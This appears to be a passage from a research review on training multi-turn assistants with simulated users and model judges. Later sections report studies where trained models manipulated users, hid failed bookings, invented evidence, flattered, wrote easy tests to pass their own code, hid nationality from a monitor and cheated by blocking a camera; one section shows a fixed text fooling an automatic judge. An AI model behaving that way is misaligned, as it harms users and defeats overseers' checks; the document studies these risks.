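| Role-play from instructions | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 59.9 | – |
| Role-play with a persona | 61.3 | – |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4 | 58.1 |

The model judges used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the final reply. In the human study, 283 participants each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. The 95% confidence interval for the 58.1% result is 54.3% to 61.8%. In direct comparisons, people also preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with simple role-play 57.3% of the time.

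This is good evidence that a more realistic simulator can produce an assistant that people prefer. But the human study covered only writing tasks, and each conversation continued from the reply the participant chose. Participants therefore compared individual replies to a shared history that mixed both assistants' writing, rather than whole conversations that each assistant had produced by itself.

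Increasing the fine-tuned simulator to 32 billion parameters raised the WildBench win rate to 75.0%, while larger role-playing models brought no significant gain. Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants with a second simulator, fine-tuned on a separate set of human conversations. The assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8 out of 100, and those trained with role-playing models scored 73.0 to 76.8. Testing with a simulator that the assistants weren't trained with is much cheaper than a user study, and here it led to the same conclusion.

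### Training for realistic behaviour

MIMESIS is a simulator trained to be difficult in the ways that people are. Phan and colleagues started with human conversations and added users' reports of why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the simulator 13 behaviours, such as hiding the criteria it will use to judge the answer or not cooperating when the agent asks for clarification. On RealUserSim, a test of how closely simulated conversations match human ones, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for the best commercial model.

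One agent then trained with MIMESIS as the simulated user, and another with GPT-5.5. Across eight environments and nine unfamiliar simulated users, the first agent averaged 29.54 and the second 26.10. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine users. Turning the simulator's private thoughts into coaching notes during training raised the average to 31.09. But all nine evaluation users were language models, and the comparison doesn't show whether MIMESIS helped because it was more realistic or because it was more difficult. An agent might benefit from practising with awkward users even if they are awkward in ways that people aren't.

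Naous and colleagues had the simulator write a private assessment of the assistant's last reply before each new message. The assessment includes a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5, which can serve as the training reward in place of a separate judge's score. This cut computation by more than half.

The simulator's ratings agree only moderately with those of real users. On 909 conversations that people had rated, the smallest simulator's average rating had a correlation of 0.38 with the human average, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size prompted to play a user. Training the assistant on the simulator's own ratings raised the share of WildBench checklist items it satisfied from 28.8% to 41.4%, slightly more than the 39.8% reached by training with role-play and a separate judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the assessments that the simulator learned from and also judged the final replies,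 so even this small advantage could reflect Gemini's biases as a judge.

Ordinary fine-tuning on human messages added only 0.8 points over role-play when the same separate judge supplied the reward. Suh and colleagues found a gain of 5.1 points in a similar comparison with an assistant of the same size. Their simulators were larger and their rewards covered complete conversations, which may explain the difference. A better simulator therefore seems to help, but the benefit depends on the rest of the training.

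### A Turing test for simulated users

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to pass for a particular person. A judge model sees the person's earlier messages and two possible next ones, one real and one generated, and gives a score, s, from 1 to 7. A 7 means that the generated message looks much more like the person's own. The reward is

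r = (min(s, 5) − 1)/6

The cap at 5 removes any incentive to seem more human than the human, which had happened in early experiments.

In a test with 360 participants, people took the generated message for the real one 57% of the time in chats and 50% in Reddit discussions. A perfect imitation would score 50%, because people could only guess. The test left no room for improvement on chats, where the simulator had already scored 49% before this training. On Reddit, the score rose from 41% to 50%, but training for similarity to the real message worked equally well. The test covered one message at a time and doesn't show whether the simulator would react realistically over a whole conversation or help to train a better assistant.

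### Taking the simulated user's information away

Another way to study a simulator is to disable part of it. *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Xiang, Pan and Wei, 2026) presents a system that recommends films over five turns. A simulated user comments on each list of ten films, and the recommender tries again. The *blind-simulator* test hid the recommendations from the simulated user, and the *noisy-feedback* test replaced the simulated user's comments with irrelevant chat.

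| Share of target films in the top ten | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.161 | 0.210 | 0.256 | 0.266 | 0.273 |
| Blind simulator | 0.161 | 0.194 | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.167 |
| Noisy feedback | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.185 | 0.178 | 0.181 |

Most of the improvement therefore depends on relevant comments that respond to the current list. But the simulated user receives only the recorded conversation and the recommendations, not the film the real person wanted, so its comments contain no new facts about that person. The extra turns may simply help the system make better use of information it already has. In one published example, the simulated user asks for superhero films with teams of heroes, but the recommender infers a preference for dark crime dramas and puts the correct film, *Joker*, first.

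### Known biases of model judges

*Position bias* means favouring a reply because of where it appears. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured it in 21 judges as the distance between the first reply's win rate and one half. The results ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the reply in one position about 69% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results largely corrects this bias.

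*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the current generation of judges. However, all five of the 2026 judges it tested favoured longer replies, and changing the order of the replies doesn't correct that. Statistical corrections for length don't prevent other ways of gaming the judge. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single text, designed to fool the judge and given as the answer to every question, achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

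*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Labels can have a similar effect. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges' verdicts shift when a label attributes a reply to the judge or to another model.

These biases do more damage in training than in a one-off test. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model trained on a judge's rewards may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of writing better replies.

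### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. All three large models then judged the resulting "students" against one another.

The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. This percentage is then averaged over the two students in a pair. In a symmetrical case, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student a win rate of about 62%, and the other judge gives that student about 38%.

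| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Average leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs wrote the data | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same family and series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |
| Same model, but it only chose between replies for DPO | 5.2 |

All these figures are for one pair, GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student. There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, so hiding which model wrote a reply would not solve the problem. In a separate test, rewriting the replies in a neutral style cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

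Two judges can disagree without either being biased, so the score alone doesn't show which is right. Li and colleagues therefore also used comparisons labelled by people. GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its outputs more often than it wrongly favoured the alternatives, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 points. Calibrating its scores on separate examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

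The lower score for DPO is somewhat reassuring for preference learning, where the large model often supplies only verdicts. But in the experiments by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o also wrote replies for the student model to learn from. In Education Dialogue, the reward-based and preference-based methods both learned from Gemini Ultra's verdicts, so leakage doesn't automatically favour either, though it could still favour whichever fits those verdicts more closely.

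### Why a win rate cannot identify a Nash policy

Comparing a policy with one fixed opponent can't show that it is a Nash policy, even if the judge is perfect. In the three-rater cycle, a policy that always gives A wins 67% of the time against an opponent that always gives B, while the Nash policy wins only 50%. But a policy that always gives C would beat the always-A policy 67% of the time, and no policy wins more than 50% of the time against the Nash policy.

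The right measure is *exploitability*, the most that any opponent can gain:

exploitability(π) = max_π′ P(π′ ≻ π) − 1/2

It is zero for a Nash policy and 0.17 for the policy that always gives A. The duality gap is twice this number. Nan and colleagues show that the same relation holds when both players are subject to a KL penalty and the penalised score replaces the win rate. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) calls a policy an ε-approximate Nash policy if its duality gap is at most ε.

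The maximum is hard to compute because it requires finding the best opponent. For single replies, the best opponent gives the strongest reply to each prompt, so a tester could sample many candidates per prompt and keep the one that beats the policy most often. For conversations, the tester could freeze the policy and train an opponent with its win rate as the reward. Either method gives a lower bound on the maximum, because a better opponent may exist. If the tester finds no opponent that beats the policy, the policy may be close to equilibrium or the search may have been poor.

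Researchers have met this problem in games. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) trained agents to play a seven-player board game and built opponents to exploit them. Against one type of exploiter, two of the trained agents seemed less exploitable than an agent that imitated human play. Against the strongest exploiters the researchers could find, this advantage was no longer clear.

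With language models, chance and the judge add further errors. Suppose a tester tries 20 opponents that all tie with the policy, using 500 comparisons each. The best of the 20 will win about 54% of the time by chance, so the tester has to check the chosen opponent on fresh prompts. An opponent trained to win may also exploit the judge, as the fixed text did on AlpacaEval. Its wins would then reveal a weakness in the judge rather than the policy, so people would have to confirm that its replies are really better.

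### An experiment that would separate the effects

Researchers would need to train four versions of the same assistant to find out whether the benefit comes from whole-conversation training or from general preferences. Two would learn from single replies and two from whole conversations. In each pair, one would use a scalar reward and the other general preferences.

The data should come from the same conversations. One group of raters would compare complete conversations that began with the same request. Another would compare two possible replies at a random turn in those conversations. Both groups would work for the same amount of time. All four versions would start from the same model and use equal computation, so the single-turn versions could train on more prompts. Each version would also need the same tuning effort, several training runs, and the same simulated user wherever training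 requires one.

A fifth version would help explain any advantage of general preferences. It would use the same preference model as the whole-conversation Nash version but train against a fixed opponent. If it did as well, the advantage would come from comparing conversations directly, not from seeking an equilibrium.

People would then talk separately with each of two assistants and say which they preferred. The four main versions form six pairs, and all six need testing because results against a common baseline might not predict direct comparisons. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability would take about 780 verdicts per pair, or 4,700 in total. At the $10 per participant that Suh and colleagues paid, this would cost about $47,000. Testing whether general preferences help more with whole conversations than with single replies would take about twice as many verdicts in the relevant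 pairs, if the difference is again 5 points.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published this experiment. Shani and colleagues, who developed MTPO, came closest by training all four kinds of model in Education Dialogue. But the penalty weights differed between methods, the students were simulated, and no people judged the results.

Suh and colleagues ran something close to the scalar half. They trained another assistant on single replies to recorded human conversations, using the same algorithm, judges and scoring rules as in their multi-turn training. On WildBench, it tied with the assistant trained on conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons. WildBench favors the single-turn assistant because it tests one reply to a recorded history. In new simulated conversations, the multi-turn assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. The human study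 did not include the single-turn assistant.

On WildBench, the single-turn assistant also beat all the assistants trained with role-playing users, in 57% to 63% of comparisons. Training on real histories one reply at a time can therefore be better than training on whole conversations with an unrealistic partner. REFUEL and MTPO both used simulated users that had not been fine-tuned on human messages, for training and for testing. Their advantage over single-turn methods could shrink or disappear with real people.

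## Users whose preferences change during the conversation

The methods described so far assume that the preferences a person uses to compare two conversations stay fixed during those conversations. But a long conversation can change what a user wants, and the user may then judge it by their new preferences. Training on such judgements can reward a model for changing the user as well as for helping them.

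### Whose preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover users whose preferences change. It adds a variable θ for the user's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for reply y to history s becomes R_θ(s, y), so the same reply can have different rewards for the same person at different times. The model's replies can change θ as well as the history.

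The total reward then depends on which state of mind does the judging:

- *initial reward*, Σ_h R_θ₀(s_h, y_h), uses the preferences from before the conversation;
- *real-time reward*, Σ_h R_θₕ(s_h, y_h), uses the preferences the user has at each turn;
- *final reward* uses the preferences from after the conversation to judge every turn.

One of their examples is Alice, who has health problems and asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later she asks for fast food anyway. The assistant can keep to her plan, or it can soothe her worries about her health and place the order. Suppose she values the two conversations like this, on a scale from 0 to 1:

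| Value to Alice | By her initial preferences | By her preferences after that conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant keeps to the plan | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Assistant soothes her and orders | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If τ = 0.1 and the reference policy keeps to the plan half the time and soothes Alice the other half, training on her initial preferences would make the assistant keep to the plan 99% of the time. Training on her final ratings would instead make it soothe her 88% of the time. Alice is truly satisfied after the second conversation, so more accurate ratings would not reveal a problem.

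Comparing conversations doesn't avoid this problem, because Alice would probably prefer whichever of the two she has just had. P(z ≻ z′) then no longer has the single value that the theorems about Nash policies require. An outside judge that reads both transcripts, like Gemini Ultra in the MTPO experiments, can supply a fixed preference, but feedback from a product's own users cannot.

Carroll and colleagues say a policy *influences* the user if θ develops differently than it would have under a policy that did nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the user. The definition of influence is deliberately neutral, because people often want a tutor or therapist to change them. Separating wanted from unwanted influence is difficult, and all eight objectives compared in the paper either reward some unwanted influence or are too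 cautious. The initial-reward objective, for example, could lead a therapy chatbot to encourage the unhealthy thinking a user arrived with. The strictest objective requires that, in every state of mind the user might reach, they would rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. In some of the paper's examples, only doing nothing meets this requirement.

### Why more turns might make it worse

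The argument that training over more turns increases the danger has four premises:

1. The judge's preferences at the end depend partly on what the model said.
2. Training favours replies that lead to better verdicts, whether they improved the conversation or changed the judge.
3. More turns make more kinds of influence possible and worthwhile.
4. Training finds some of these, including some that users would have objected to beforehand.

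The first premise is hard to dispute when the user is the judge. The second follows from the training objective, because a Q-value contains no record of how the final verdict came about.

For the third, Carroll and colleagues give two reasons. Some influence takes several steps, so training over fewer steps cannot produce it. Other influence lowers reward at first and raises it later. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially hates them, so the first one gives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one gives +100. Under real-time reward, converting him increases the total only if training counts at least three steps. They prove a general version for users who have two possible states of mind and can change permanently from one to the other. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change, a long enough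 horizon always creates an incentive to cause it.

But a longer horizon can also remove an incentive. Clickbait is the best choice over one step because it gets a click, but a bad one over many because it loses the user's trust. Under final reward, there is an incentive to convert Bob even with a horizon of one. The third premise is therefore true of only some kinds of influence, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive. The fourth premise has to be tested by experiment.

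### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round the model talked to users, received ratings and learned from the best- and worst-rated conversations. The simulated users were based on about 128,000 generated starting situations in four settings.

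| Setting | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | To encourage harmful wishes, such as drug use |
| Booking help | 2 | To hide a failed booking or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | To play down the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The model already had safety training and rarely misbehaved at the start, except when advising on risky actions and, more mildly, when agreeing with users' politics. It learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings, and the behaviour became more extreme as training went on. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

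In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users exploitable, meaning that they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful wishes. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. The majority's ratings do not prevent this because a policy can reply differently to each conversation history. If the history shows what kind of user is asking, the best-rated reply to that user does not depend on how rare such users are.

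This targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini labelled harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking.

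These results are good evidence for the second premise but not for the third, because two of the four settings had only a single turn. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but training was unstable at that length, and they suspect their method was too weak to find longer strategies. They designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist but not how common they are. They also say the feedback in the risky-action setting was unrealistic.

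### Training to persuade

Newer experiments reward persuasion directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8B models, Qwen and Llama, to write single messages (sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts) that a simulated audience would choose over a rival's. They checked both models for five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product, and found that it became more common in nine of the ten cases. The largest increase, 189%, was in disinformation in Qwen's posts, which rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, while disinformation in Llama's posts fell. People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, so at least some of the persuasive gain carried over to real readers.

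Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen3 models to play the prosecutor over three turns in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger model played a juror who reported the probability of voting to convict. The reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With jurors who started at 10%, training raised the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for the 4B prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the 8B one. The prosecutors went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to inventing more than six. They also invented more in two tasks they had not trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

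Logical argument also went with larger shifts in belief, so the reward did not require dishonesty, but it did not distinguish argument from fabrication either. Some of the fabrication was not deliberate, since the prosecutors got worse during training at recognising that their own claims were unsupported. The best remedy combined instructions on honest persuasion, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. Wei and colleagues did not train a one-turn prosecutor for comparison, so their results don't show whether the extra turns mattered.

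Generalising from any one of these tasks is also risky. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ranked six frontier models by how often they manipulated in each of six environments. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one environment barely predicted its rank in another.

*PRISM-X* (2026) measured flattery turn by turn and found that in conversations with people, each side's flattery encouraged more from the other. But when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less flattering in its next turn. Experiments with simulated users could therefore miss a feedback loop that develops only over several turns with a real person.

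### Flattery without a long horizon

The best-known case of a model learning to please its users involved feedback on single replies. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, and it began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

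Tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and the company went ahead. OpenAI's account is an early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with the model develop over time. *Position* (2026), a paper on users' well-being, argues that commercial incentives also encourage this short-term focus, because companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

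If short-term feedback is the problem, collecting feedback later could solve it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. They trained one version of Llama-3-8B on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. Language models supplied the training ratings, and 200 people took part in the final test. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about products whose features were hidden.

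| Average result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, although one often led people to buy the wrong product. This is strong evidence that waiting for the outcome can discourage pleasing but false answers. However, the buyers found out only after the conversation had ended, so a rating at the last turn would have come too early. Whole-conversation feedback penalises such answers only if the user sees the consequences before rating the conversation, for instance when someone tries a suggested repair and reports that it failed.

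Hindsight also corrects users' beliefs rather than their preferences. Liang and colleagues gave each participant a fixed requirement, so a disappointed buyer still wanted the same thing as at the start. Alice no longer wants to keep to her diet, so even her later rating would favour the assistant that talked her out of it.

### Far-sighted approval for one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose separating planning from training. In *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

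π(s) = arg max_y [r(s, y) + approval(s, y)]

MONA uses an overseer's forecast of a reply's consequences, while REFUEL and MTPO use the actual consequences. The overseer must not see what happened next. In a conversation, an overseer could approve a clarifying question because it will probably help. But a reply that quietly prepares the user to give a better rating five turns later would not be rewarded for that rating. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA, an agent has no incentive to choose actions that control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to choose actions that mislead the overseer about their merits.

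MONA was tested on two-step tasks using Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

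In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

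These experiments are the cleanest tests of the third premise because both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the result of the second. The longer horizon led to manipulation, but the model exploited a set of tests and a monitor, not a person whose preferences it could change. None of the experiments involved ordinary dialogue.

A third task, set in a small grid world, shows how much the results depend on the overseer. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by first blocking a camera. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the original data that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the best agent also never cheated,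 but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little to cheat.

MONA's main drawback is that a model can't learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In dialogue, the overseer would have to predict how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation, and MTPO's developers doubted that people could do this.

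Letting the overseer see the outcome would make its job easier but can bring the problem back. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish each loan application and used the result as the approval, the trained model went back to encoding nationality. They therefore disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight, at least for future systems with superhuman abilities. Hindsight helps against a false promise in one reply, but it also rewards any hidden plan that leads to a good-looking outcome. MONA has the opposite weakness, since Farquhar and colleagues say it can't stop a model from flattering users in individual replies. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is enough.

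### When changing the user is the task

Sometimes training is meant to change the user. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,222 scenarios in which a model comforts someone, refuses a request under pressure, makes up for its own mistake or builds rapport. After each reply, the simulated user updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model. The final score is the average progress towards a target on each. If negative emotion falls from 80 to 50 with a target of 30, and the relationship number rises from 10 to 20 with a target of 50, the score is (0.6 + 0.25)/2, or 42.5 on the benchmark's scale of −100 to 100.

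Training on this score, with extra credit for the turns that improved the user's state, raised Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to +22.4. Part of the gain was specific to the simulator used in training. The trained 32B model scored 28.7 with that simulator, higher than any of the 15 models in the original comparison. With a different simulator it scored 18.9, which would put it behind seven of them.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the scenario. A grieving user probably wants to feel better, so their initial and final preferences agree. A user who is angry about the model's mistake may have good reason to be, and the score doesn't separately measure whether the model fixed it. The simulated user is supposed to react to whether the mistake was fixed, but a reply that calms them without solving anything would earn the same reward. In the rapport scenarios, the model starts the conversation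 with someone who has not asked for a closer relationship.

Refusing under pressure was the hardest task. All 15 models left the user in a worse state than at the start, and training raised the 8B model only from −21.4 to +0.2. Zhu and colleagues set the target so that a good refusal leaves the user calmer but not fully satisfied, which removes some of the incentive to give in. They collected more than 4,000 human judgements of which model handled a scenario better, and the resulting ranking mostly agreed with the simulator's (correlation 0.82). That supports using the benchmark to compare existing models. But the published human ranking leaves out the models trained on the score, which have had the most opportunity to learn to improve a user's mood without helping.
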